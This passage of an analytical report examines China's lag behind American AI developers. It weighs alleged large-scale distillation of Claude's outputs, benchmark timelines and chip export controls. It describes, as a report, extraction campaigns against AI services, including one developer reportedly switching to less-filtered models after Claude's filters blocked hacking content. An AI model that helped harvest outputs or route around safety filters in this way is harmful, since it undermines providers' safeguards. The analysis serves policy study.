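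According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own, and kept some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic traced the traffic through account records, technical metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its figures measure how much text the developers collected, not how much their models improved.

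Lambert estimated that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which puts the February campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is a lot for fine-tuning. OpenThoughts 3, a well-known public collection of reasoning examples from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though much of that could be repetition, since an agent rereads its earlier work at every step.

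In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest version of the claim in a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

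The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but their published evidence doesn't establish it. Billions of tokens is no more than researchers put in public data sets. The advisory also lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1. DeepSeek could have used those for later versions, but not for the original R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025. The list doesn't include o1, the model that R1 most resembled.

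The timing is also a problem for the agencies' claim that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out only 37 days after Fable 5. Fable's outputs could have improved the last stages of training, but K3's pre-training was probably finished or well under way before anyone outside Anthropic could use Fable at scale.

CNAS also considers distillation a serious threat but is more open about the limits of the evidence. It mainly argues that Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. It adds that Chinese engineers have spoken of relying on shortcuts, and that China has a less developed industry for producing expert training data. Measuring the gain from distillation properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have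 neither the model nor the data, and two such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Benchmark results don't settle the question either. Chinese models are closer to American ones on software repairs than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if coding skill is easier to distill. But CNAS points out that the same pattern would appear if Chinese companies had concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

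The Decoder sees a stronger clue in Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Filters on the public versions of Claude block advanced requests about attacks, so a company training on Claude's outputs would have collected few examples of them. This partly fits Anthropic's September account, in which Z.ai gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable because of the filters and turned to models with weaker ones. But Anthropic also says its research found that a student model can gain dangerous skills even from exchanges that barely cover them. If so, the missing examples may not explain much of Kimi K3's weakness, and Moonshot may just have put less work into hacking.

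Lambert was more skeptical in February. He thought the volumes attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but he didn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese developers' abilities, and he thought its effect was hard to convert into months of lag. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to be negligible. That already looked a little harsh, because his own estimate of tokens per exchange puts the total at 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and the top of that range is nearly as much as DeepSeek used to train its small R1 models. The figure of 12 million exchanges in two weeks has since made his judgment out of date. His argument about reinforcement learning still holds because it doesn't depend on volume.

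Lambert also objects to the term "distillation attacks". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he agrees that the United States should stop companies from breaking into or tricking American services, but worries that the phrase will discredit a method that universities and small companies need.

People close to the events are similarly split. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, accept that the size of the effect is disputed, but argue that any distillation makes China's abilities look more homegrown than they are. They compare the risk with the Cold War "missile gap",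 when American policymakers overestimated the Soviet arsenal and planned badly as a result.

Chinese officials have defended distillation and rejected the accusations. Reuters reports that when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. That month, China's commerce ministry responded to the claims about Kimi K3, saying that the accusations lack evidence and legal backing and amount to a double standard, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. After the September advisory, a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance, as reported in The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. That explanation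 is hard to reconcile with the published Chinese papers that describe training on OpenAI's outputs.

### Copying in the other direction

American companies copy Chinese developers too, mostly by using their open weights, which is generally allowed. Lambert says that companies adapting open models to specific, valuable tasks have mostly started from Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM, and that GLM-5.2 sped this up. In July he expected that further training of Kimi K3 could bring it level with Claude Opus and GPT in many specialized areas. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their cloud services, as CNAS notes, although Anthropic has accused all three Chinese developers of distilling Claude.

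Training methods spread the same way. Lambert describes the training of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as closer to that of DeepSeek's R1 than that of DeepSeek's newer V4. Microsoft trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, combined them by training one model on their reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The resemblance doesn't prove that Microsoft copied DeepSeek, but R1's training method was public.

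Evidence that American companies distill Chinese models is much weaker. In CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026), China's commerce ministry says that many have done so. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't present them as established.

A leader gains less from copying than a follower does. It can pick up cheaper methods, but a weaker model has few abilities that the leader's own model lacks. The American companies that benefit most are those behind the frontier, which can start from a strong model without paying to train one. Some of what they download may have originated in American models, since anyone can distill a Chinese open-weight model that was trained on Claude's outputs.

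## What does imitation economics predict for AI, and does the record fit?

The research on older industries and on technology crossing borders suggests four things about a country that mostly copies the AI frontier:

1. The lag persists, because the follower is copying a target that keeps moving.
2. The lag is shorter for abilities that anyone can see in a model's outputs, and longer for those that depend on know-how the leader keeps to itself.
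3. When the frontier speeds up, the lag shrinks in months but widens in level.
4. Copying costs less than inventing, but copying alone doesn't put the follower in front.

China's record since 2023 fits all four, though none of them is precise enough to be easy to refute.

### A lag of five to twelve months

Suppose a leading company takes 12 months to develop a model and the follower starts copying it on launch day. In the simple lag model, Mansfield's average time ratio of 0.7 gives a lag of about eight months, and ratios of 0.4 and 1.0 give lags of about five and twelve months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months for China, which falls inside that range.

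This is a weak test. About half of Mansfield's products fell outside that range of ratios, so a lag of three or 15 months wouldn't have contradicted him. The 12-month development time is also an assumption. If development takes six months, the predicted lag is two to six months, and if it takes 18, the lag is seven to 18. Together, these ranges cover nearly every published estimate of China's lag. The prediction would have failed only if Chinese companies had matched each American model within weeks or had needed several years.

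### American firsts and Chinese matches

A better test is to follow particular models. The table below uses Epoch AI's capability scores as of 1 September 2026 to show when a Chinese model first came within one point of a given American model, the margin Epoch uses for a tie, and when a Chinese model first beat it outright.

| American model | First Chinese match | Lag in months | First Chinese model to beat it | Lag in months |
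|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | Qwen2-72B (Jun 2024) | 14.8 | Qwen2.5-72B (Sep 2024) | 18.2 |
| o1-preview (Sep 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | 4.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | Updated DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 5.3 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Jul 2025) | 7.2 |
| o3 (Apr 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Nov 2025) | 6.7 | Kimi K2.5 (Jan 2026) | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen 3.6 Plus (Mar 2026) | 7.8 | GLM-5.1 (Apr 2026) | 8.0 |
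| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Kimi K3 (Jul 2026) | 5.3 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Apr 2026) | None by the end of August | | None by the end of August | |

The dates are approximate because most scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, enough to move a match to an earlier or later release. In Epoch's older data, the GPT-4 match falls in May 2024 instead of June.

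R1 famously matched o1-preview, an early version of o1. The full o1 was still three points ahead when R1 came out, and Chinese developers did not match it until May.

Opus 4.6 was first in only some skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored the same on general capability eight weeks earlier. A Chinese model matched Opus 4.6 sooner in hacking than in general capability. According to Import AI (2026), AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older, on 70 narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 was three points short of Opus 4.6 on Epoch's general scale.

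The 15-month lag behind GPT-4 is the outlier, and a late start could explain it. If a Chinese company had started copying a 12-month project six months after GPT-4's launch, at the average speed Mansfield found, it would have finished about 14 months after the launch.

### Is the lag closing?

Since o1-preview, Chinese developers have taken between 4.3 and 7.8 months to match each American model in the table, with no clear trend. Lambert (2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*) similarly thought in February that the gap for open-weight models was holding steady at about six months, and that a gap of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. He was surprised that the gap wasn't growing, given how much more computing power and data the American companies have.

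Other measures suggest that the lag is closing. In Raschka's data, the lag on the day the weights came out fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But these are only three releases, and K3.1 Pro's lag has grown since.

The gap in points moves even more. In October, the Chinese commentator 佘 reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026) that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index from 12 points to three. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Unless a change in the index's tests explains the reversal, new American releases erased all or nearly all of the gain in six weeks.

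Forecasts that extend trend lines disagree about whether open-weight models will soon catch up with closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted curves to METR's time horizons and found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But the open models' horizon was doubling every 3.9 months and the closed models' every 5.5. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months. scaling01 puts the frontier's doubling time at about four months. With that figure, the two horizons grow at nearly the same rate, and catching up would take more than ten years.

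### When will China match Mythos Preview?

In July, scaling01 projected from a trend line that the best Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The 90% band for that date ran from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, and the 90% interval for Mythos Preview's score was 158 to 166. Trend lines for single companies were steeper and gave earlier dates, 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December 2026 for Z.ai.

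Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 nearly two points higher than the forecast had assumed, which put it closer to 161. Epoch's new scores also raised Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from about 160 to 162.5. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, Mythos Preview's score would probably have risen too, leaving K3 no closer to it than before.

Two later Chinese models could have changed the date. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*), but Epoch's September data don't include it. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It scored 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, according to Raschka, and no closed model before Fable 5.1 had scored that high. K3.1 Pro therefore beat Fable 5, which scaling01 had put within a point of Mythos Preview. By this comparison, China matched Mythos Preview's general ability in October,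 six and a half months after Mythos Preview launched and two months before the forecast band began.

The weakness in this match is that the forecast was for Epoch's index, on which Chinese models look further behind than on the Progress Index. K3's lag at launch was about seven weeks longer on Epoch's index. Adding seven weeks to K3.1 Pro's 52-day lag puts it level with the American frontier of mid-July, when Fable 5 still had the top score. So the match probably holds, but it would fail if Mythos Preview's true score were near the top of its interval.

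It doesn't extend to hacking, at which Mythos Preview was unusually strong. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Tests of the public model will therefore understate what Moonshot can build. If other Chinese companies do the same, outsiders won't be able to measure China's lag in hacking from its published models.

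### Visible abilities and hidden know-how

K3.1 Pro is at the frontier on some tests and far behind on others. 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that it had the highest score, 67%, in Artificial Analysis' runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents working at the command line. In Moonshot's runs, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

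Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests engineering judgment with 60 tasks in which an agent has to choose an architecture, spot hidden risks and recognize when technically correct code shouldn't be shipped. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, Opus 5.5 scored 45.6% and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%. These results fit the prediction, since a rival can see working code in a model's outputs but can't easily see how Anthropic teaches judgment. However, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, so it seems that only one or two companies have this know-how and that Google lacks it as much as Moonshot does.

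Economic theory offers a second explanation, based on how costly mistakes are. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) classifies tasks by their length and by how forgiving they are, meaning how easily someone can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability g, and it can retry a failed step ℓ times. If the model can keep track of the whole task, its chance of finishing is

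chance of success = [1 − (1 − g)^(1 + ℓ)]^n

For a task with 20 steps, a leader that gets 98% of steps right and a follower that gets 90% right, the result depends heavily on the retries:

| Retries allowed per step | Follower | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 67% |
| One | 82% | 99% |
| Two | 98% | more than 99% |

A follower can therefore be almost as useful as the leader at debugging, where a failed test reveals the mistake, but much worse at drug development, where mistakes are hidden or irreversible. The paper predicts that cheap imitators will catch up fastest on long tasks where mistakes are easy to spot and fix.

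Some of the record fits the prediction. scaling01 notes that K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, where a program can measure the speed and the model can try again. But AISI's hacking tests are evidence against it. The long simulated attacks have no active defenders, so mistakes do little harm, yet Import AI reports that the open-weight lag was somewhat longer there than on the short tasks. Length seems to be an obstacle for followers even when mistakes do little harm.

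Lambert expects open-weight models to stay close in coding for a related reason. Developers can train on public code and check the results automatically. He adds that the leading American companies have a better sense of which abilities matter. This is also know-how that a rival can't copy from a transcript.

We can't tell these explanations apart from the record, because coding is visible, tolerant of errors and easy to check, and it is also what customers pay for.

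### A faster frontier

The American frontier sped up during 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April and estimates that progress became 90% faster. Epoch's later data show a larger jump, from 6 to 14 points a year. Imitation economics predicts that China's lag would then have shrunk when measured in months and widened when measured in points.

The next table compares the best model from each country every six months, using Epoch's September data. The lag is the time since an American model first scored at least as high as the best Chinese one.

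| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | GPT-4 | Yi-34B | 9 | 9.6 |
| Jul 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-72B | 5 | 15.6 |
| Jan 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Jul 2025 | o3-pro | Updated DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Qwen3.7-Max | 9 | 6.6 |

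The average lag fell from nearly 13 months in the two earlier rows to about six in the four later ones, while the average gap rose from seven points to eight. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the gap often moves by four or five points between rows, so a one-point rise is weak evidence. Two weeks after the last row, K3 cut the gap to five points.

A faster frontier alone would not explain the whole drop in months. The earlier model, in which the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each year, can be set to give the later average of six months. Slowing the frontier from 14 points a year to 6 then lengthens the lag to only about nine months, not 13. This assumes that points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If that is roughly right, Chinese developers have also become faster at copying, or they started late on GPT-4.

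Measuring the gap in releases instead of days gives clearer support for the claim that it is widening. Cloutier and colleagues found that the leading American companies released a model every 213 days on average in the first era of language models, and every 51 days in the agent era. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 took 451 days, or about two releases at the old pace. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 146 days, but that was nearly three releases at the new pace.

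### Cheap copying without overtaking

Chinese models have ranked first on single tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, but not on a broad index. K3.1 Pro came close to leading one in October, but it was inefficient. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model generated 150 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models.

Whether trend lines show Chinese companies overtaking American ones depends on the index. On Epoch's index, scaling01 found that the lines don't cross. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, while Z.ai was gaining 16 and Moonshot 14. On the Intelligence Index, the Chinese trend line crosses the American one in late 2027, and Moonshot's passes Anthropic's as early as February. scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more.

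If Moonshot did take the lead, it would be hard to tell whether copying alone had been enough, because the company also invents. According to 佘, Moonshot attributes K3's gains mainly to new designs for the model and its training. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios (*Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026) that he doesn't think distillation can explain away K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI would gain from the opposite conclusion.

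佘 argues that distillation helps a company follow but not lead, and cites K3.1 Pro as evidence that Chinese companies don't depend on distillation, because the model appeared after American companies had tightened their defenses. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and could have used the exchanges with Claude that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot had collected by July.

In the months before K3.1 Pro, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max on 2 August and DeepSeek updated V4 Pro on 13 August, according to Epoch AI's data, although neither beat K3. 佘 therefore overstates the lull by describing this period as a silence in which Chinese companies released only light, fast models.

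There is less evidence that copying is cheaper, because no company has published the full cost of its research. Some Chinese companies spend far less on compute than Anthropic does, but their models are also weaker.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

All these predictions assume that the leader's pace doesn't depend on its lead. That could change if the best models do much of the research that produces the next ones.

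Suppose AI triples the pace of its owner's research once it reaches a certain level, and the leader reaches that level six months before the follower. In those six months, the leader makes what would have been 18 months of progress at the old pace. The follower's pace then triples too. The lag is still six months, but the gap in capability is three times as wide as before.

The lag itself grows if AI helps the follower less than the leader, perhaps because the follower has fewer chips for running experiments and copies of the AI. If the leader's research triples in speed while the follower's only doubles, the follower is 12 months late in reaching the level the leader attains after one year of faster research, and 18 months late in reaching the level the leader attains after two. The leader's 1.5-fold speed advantage in this example is smaller than the one Parrack estimates for a leading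 American developer.

The example leaves out copying, which would help the follower and which AI could speed up along with invention. K3's skill at writing chip code is an early sign that followers will share in the benefits, since faster code lets a developer run more experiments. The matched pairs don't show the lag lengthening so far. Anthropic's rapid gains on Epoch's index could be the start of a longer lag, but they depend heavily on scaling01's estimate for a single model.

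### Withheld models and a Chinese first

A follower can't train on the outputs of a model it can't use. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it gave Mythos Preview to selected users. In July, scaling01 guessed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training, and both came out in September. If the guess is right, imitators had to wait at least six weeks after training ended before they could use each model.

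Longer delays before release would lengthen the real lag without changing the measured one. If an American company used a model privately for six months before releasing it, a Chinese company that relied on its outputs would start six months later. News that a method works would still get out, so withholding a model would slow some kinds of copying more than others.

If China reached an advance first, the leader and the imitator would switch roles. Lambert thinks this would most likely happen through a fundamental discovery, such as a way to cut the cost of training a hundredfold. He thinks China is the most likely place for such a discovery because its companies build openly on one another's work, but he still considers a Chinese lead less likely than a continued lag.

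The American lag would then depend on what the Chinese company published. If it released the weights, American companies could run and adapt the model the same day, and a published method would help them build their next model. If it kept the model closed, they would have only its outputs to study, as Chinese companies do with Claude.

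## What does the length of the lag say about chip export controls?

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, largely to keep Chinese AI behind. Critics cite the short lag as proof that the policy failed, while supporters reply that Chinese companies got the chips anyway. Many of those chips reached China in ways the rules then allowed.

### From selling chips to renting them

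The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted exports to China of the fastest AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H800, that stayed within the limits. A second rule in October 2023 covered the H800, so Nvidia designed the H20. In December 2024 the bureau targeted China's own chip production with new controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

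The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have extended licensing to most of the world, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration never enforced it. Controls on direct sales to China also loosened after a brief tightening. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licenses for the H20, which froze orders, but by July Nvidia said it would get the licenses. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials decide case by case on licenses they had previously refused by default, for chips like the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. By June there was so much confusion that the bureau had to issue guidance that companies with Chinese parents still needed licenses, according to the law firm Holland & Knight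 (2026).

Throughout this period, a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a data center abroad, because the law covered chip sales but not remote use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change that, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described Moonshot looking for rented chips in Europe as late as November.

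The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its stated aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or parent company in China. They also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

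Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units, and the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions", which matters most to operators who want to buy more American chips.

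The limit applies to a single data center or to several that work together as one, so an operator could keep serving Chinese customers from many small, separate sites. Those sites might be enough for running finished models, but a large training run needs its chips to work together.

### Did the controls fail, or did Chinese companies get around them?

Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls, so denying chips can't preserve a lead.

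His figure of two or three months is at the low end of the estimates. CAISI's own tests that spring put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Epoch AI's data show that the lag has shrunk since 2024, but faster progress at the American frontier accounts for part of that. The long lag behind GPT-4 is also a poor baseline, because it probably had little to do with the controls. The first rule was only five months old when GPT-4 came out, and Chinese companies could still buy H800s.

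Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the opposite case. It argues that Chinese developers have the talent to compete and lack only computing power, and that they keep the gap small by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. It cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

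The chip counts support Anthropic's view of the size of the leak. By the central estimates, smuggled and rented chips make up more than half of the roughly 3 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies could use.

The evidence on particular models is weaker. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia hardware to develop Kimi K3. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract, obtained by Bloomberg and disputed by Moonshot, for 32 servers with banned chips. With the usual eight chips each, those servers would have about the computing power of 640 H100s, far too little to explain K3.

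Anthropic's argument also has a weak point. If Chinese companies stay close partly through distillation, a short lag doesn't show how much the leaked chips contributed.

Graylin and Anthropic are also partly answering different questions, so both could be right. Anthropic asks whether chips matter, and companies that break the law to get them evidently think they do. Graylin asks whether a government can keep chips out of China, which the US government has so far not done well. But the claim that nobody has properly tested the controls can be used to explain away any short lag, unless its supporters say how long the lag would be if the leaks stopped.

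### Why old chips matter to new models

Export controls stop new chip sales but don't take away the chips a buyer already has. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for R1, and released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the rule that ended H800 sales to China. R1 did more than any other model to persuade people that the controls had failed, but DeepSeek used a chip that Nvidia could legally sell before that rule.

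When a country buys chips more slowly, its stock is older on average. If China's stock grew 1.5-fold a year, two-thirds of its computing power would come from chips more than a year old. At the worldwide growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, the share would be about 30%. Both figures ignore chips that wear out. Developers also build on older models, so part of the computing behind the resulting models was done long before their release. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

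The effect of even a perfect control would therefore build up slowly. Suppose China never got another chip, while American computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold a year for both sides. The American advantage would grow 3.3-fold each year, and the lag by

ln(3.3) / ln(3.3 × 3) = 0.52 years

The lag would grow by about six months after one year and by about a year after two years. The actual controls allowed legal sales of about a million Nvidia chips in 2024 alone, so a much smaller effect is not surprising.

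### A long lag would not settle it either

In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months. The article lists export controls, immature Chinese chips and the American crackdown on distillation as pressures on Chinese developers. If the lag grows, the effects of these pressures will be hard to separate.

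*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November and missed the date. One unnamed person attributed the delay partly to better American defenses against distillation and expected the new chip rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Because GLM-5.5 was late before the rule could have had much effect, a long lag in early 2027 would not be due only to the rule.

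Some of the chip shortage is also Beijing's choice. Graylin points out that after Washington allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government required its companies to get approval to buy the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks suggested that Nvidia had not sold any in China by the spring of 2026. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. And if American progress slowed, China's lag in months would grow even if its chip supply stayed the same.

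### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls on the lag is the lag with them minus the lag there would have been without them. Nobody can observe the second number, so analysts have to estimate it.

The controls don't stop French companies from buying as many Nvidia chips as they can afford, yet in 2025 Mistral trailed the best Chinese developers as well as the American ones. Unrestricted access to chips is therefore not enough to keep a country close to the frontier. But France is a poor guide to how China would have done without the controls, because Alibaba and ByteDance would have spent far more on chips than Mistral did.

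Economists have had more success measuring what the controls cost American companies. Crosignani, Han and colleagues found in a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value after Washington put their Chinese customers under export controls. They could compare many affected and unaffected suppliers, but economists can't do the same for China's AI industry, because there is only one and all of it is under the controls.

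A third possibility is to compare the lag before and after a sudden change, such as the February 2027 deadline for data centers. But the time Chinese companies take to match a leading American model already varies by a few months, so a two-month effect would be hard to detect from two or three releases.

### How far could the lag move?

The compute-to-lag formula gives a rough idea of how large an effect to expect. The table applies it to the American stock of 12.8 million H100 equivalents and different amounts of Chinese computing power. The assumptions are the same as before, with training compute growing 4.1-fold a year and algorithms spreading either at once or with the same lag as capabilities.

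| Chips that Chinese companies can use | Million H100 equivalents | American advantage | Lag if algorithms spread at once | Lag if algorithms are equally late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls (a guess) | 4.3 | 3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Chips in China, plus rented ones | 3.0 | 4.3 | 7 months | 12 months |
| Chips in China only | 2.0 | 6.4 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Chips in China, without smuggled ones | 1.3 | 9.8 | 11 months | 19 months |

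If the new rule ended all renting, it would add two to three and a half months to the expected lag. If the United States had also stopped all smuggling, the lag would be another two to three and a half months longer. The differences between rows are more reliable than the lags themselves, which are mostly longer than the measured lags. The comparison is rough because the figure for rented chips is a forecast for 2026, while the others are counts for the end of 2025. It also leaves out the expected growth in rented capacity, so the rule could add more to the lag later.

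Anthropic thinks that acting against both chip leaks and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study in which stricter controls give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China. Raising that ratio from 4.3 to 11 adds about four and a half to eight months to the lead. With Epoch AI's average lag of seven months, the total is roughly 12 to 15 months, at the bottom of Anthropic's range. With the three months that Raschka measured in December, it is only eight to 11. The rest of the lead Anthropic describes would have to come from stopping distillation, or from AI that speeds up the leader's research.

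### The best model, the number of copies and the pace of research

A developer uses chips to train its best model, run copies of it for customers and test ideas for the next one. The lag measures only the best model, and training that model may be the hardest of the three uses for export controls to limit.

A single training run uses a small part of a country's chips. If H100s run at 40% of their peak speed, a common efficiency, about 1,300 of them, less than a thousandth of China's stock, could have trained R1 in three months. Even the 760 H100s that the new rule allows could have trained it in about five months.

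Frontier training runs have grown since then. If they kept growing 4.1-fold a year from Epoch AI's guess for o1, a frontier run in December 2026 would occupy about 215,000 H100s for three months. That many chips is about a tenth of China's stock at the end of 2025 and more than twice Huawei's site at Horinger. On 760 H100s, the run would take about 70 years. China could still gather enough chips for one such run, but it would be much harder to supply several companies each doing one on top of their other uses for chips. So controls that couldn't have prevented R1 may restrict today's models much more.

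The chip shortage is easiest to see in how many copies of a model a company can run. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions within four days of launching K3 because it couldn't keep up with demand. K3's benchmark scores were unaffected. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that the company mainly wanted European chips for running models, although it also asked about training. Publishing the weights eases the problem because customers abroad can run the model on their own chips, but Moonshot earns less from them.

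The pace of research probably has the largest effect on future lags, and the most direct evidence on it comes from Moonshot. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

Suppose each new model is two months behind the American frontier when it comes out, and the lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. With a release every six months, the average lag is five months. With one release a year, the average is eight months, and the lag reaches 14 months just before each release. This assumes the later models would be just as close to the frontier on release day. The formula gives a similar answer. If losing half its computing power doubles Moonshot's release interval, the expected lag grows by three to six months.

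This is a forecast from unnamed sources about a complete loss of access. Some data centers may get licenses, others may stay under the threshold, and Moonshot may find chips elsewhere. China's lag would grow less than Moonshot's if a competitor with more chips in China, such as Alibaba, released a better model in the meantime.

### Substitution, efficiency and lost sales

Critics also argue that the controls help China in the long run by pushing it to make its own chips, and some evidence supports them. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before the controls, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at 50% in May 2025. The best American chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 and three times as fast in 2025. Graylin adds that DeepSeek and Z.ai have been adapting models to Chinese chips.

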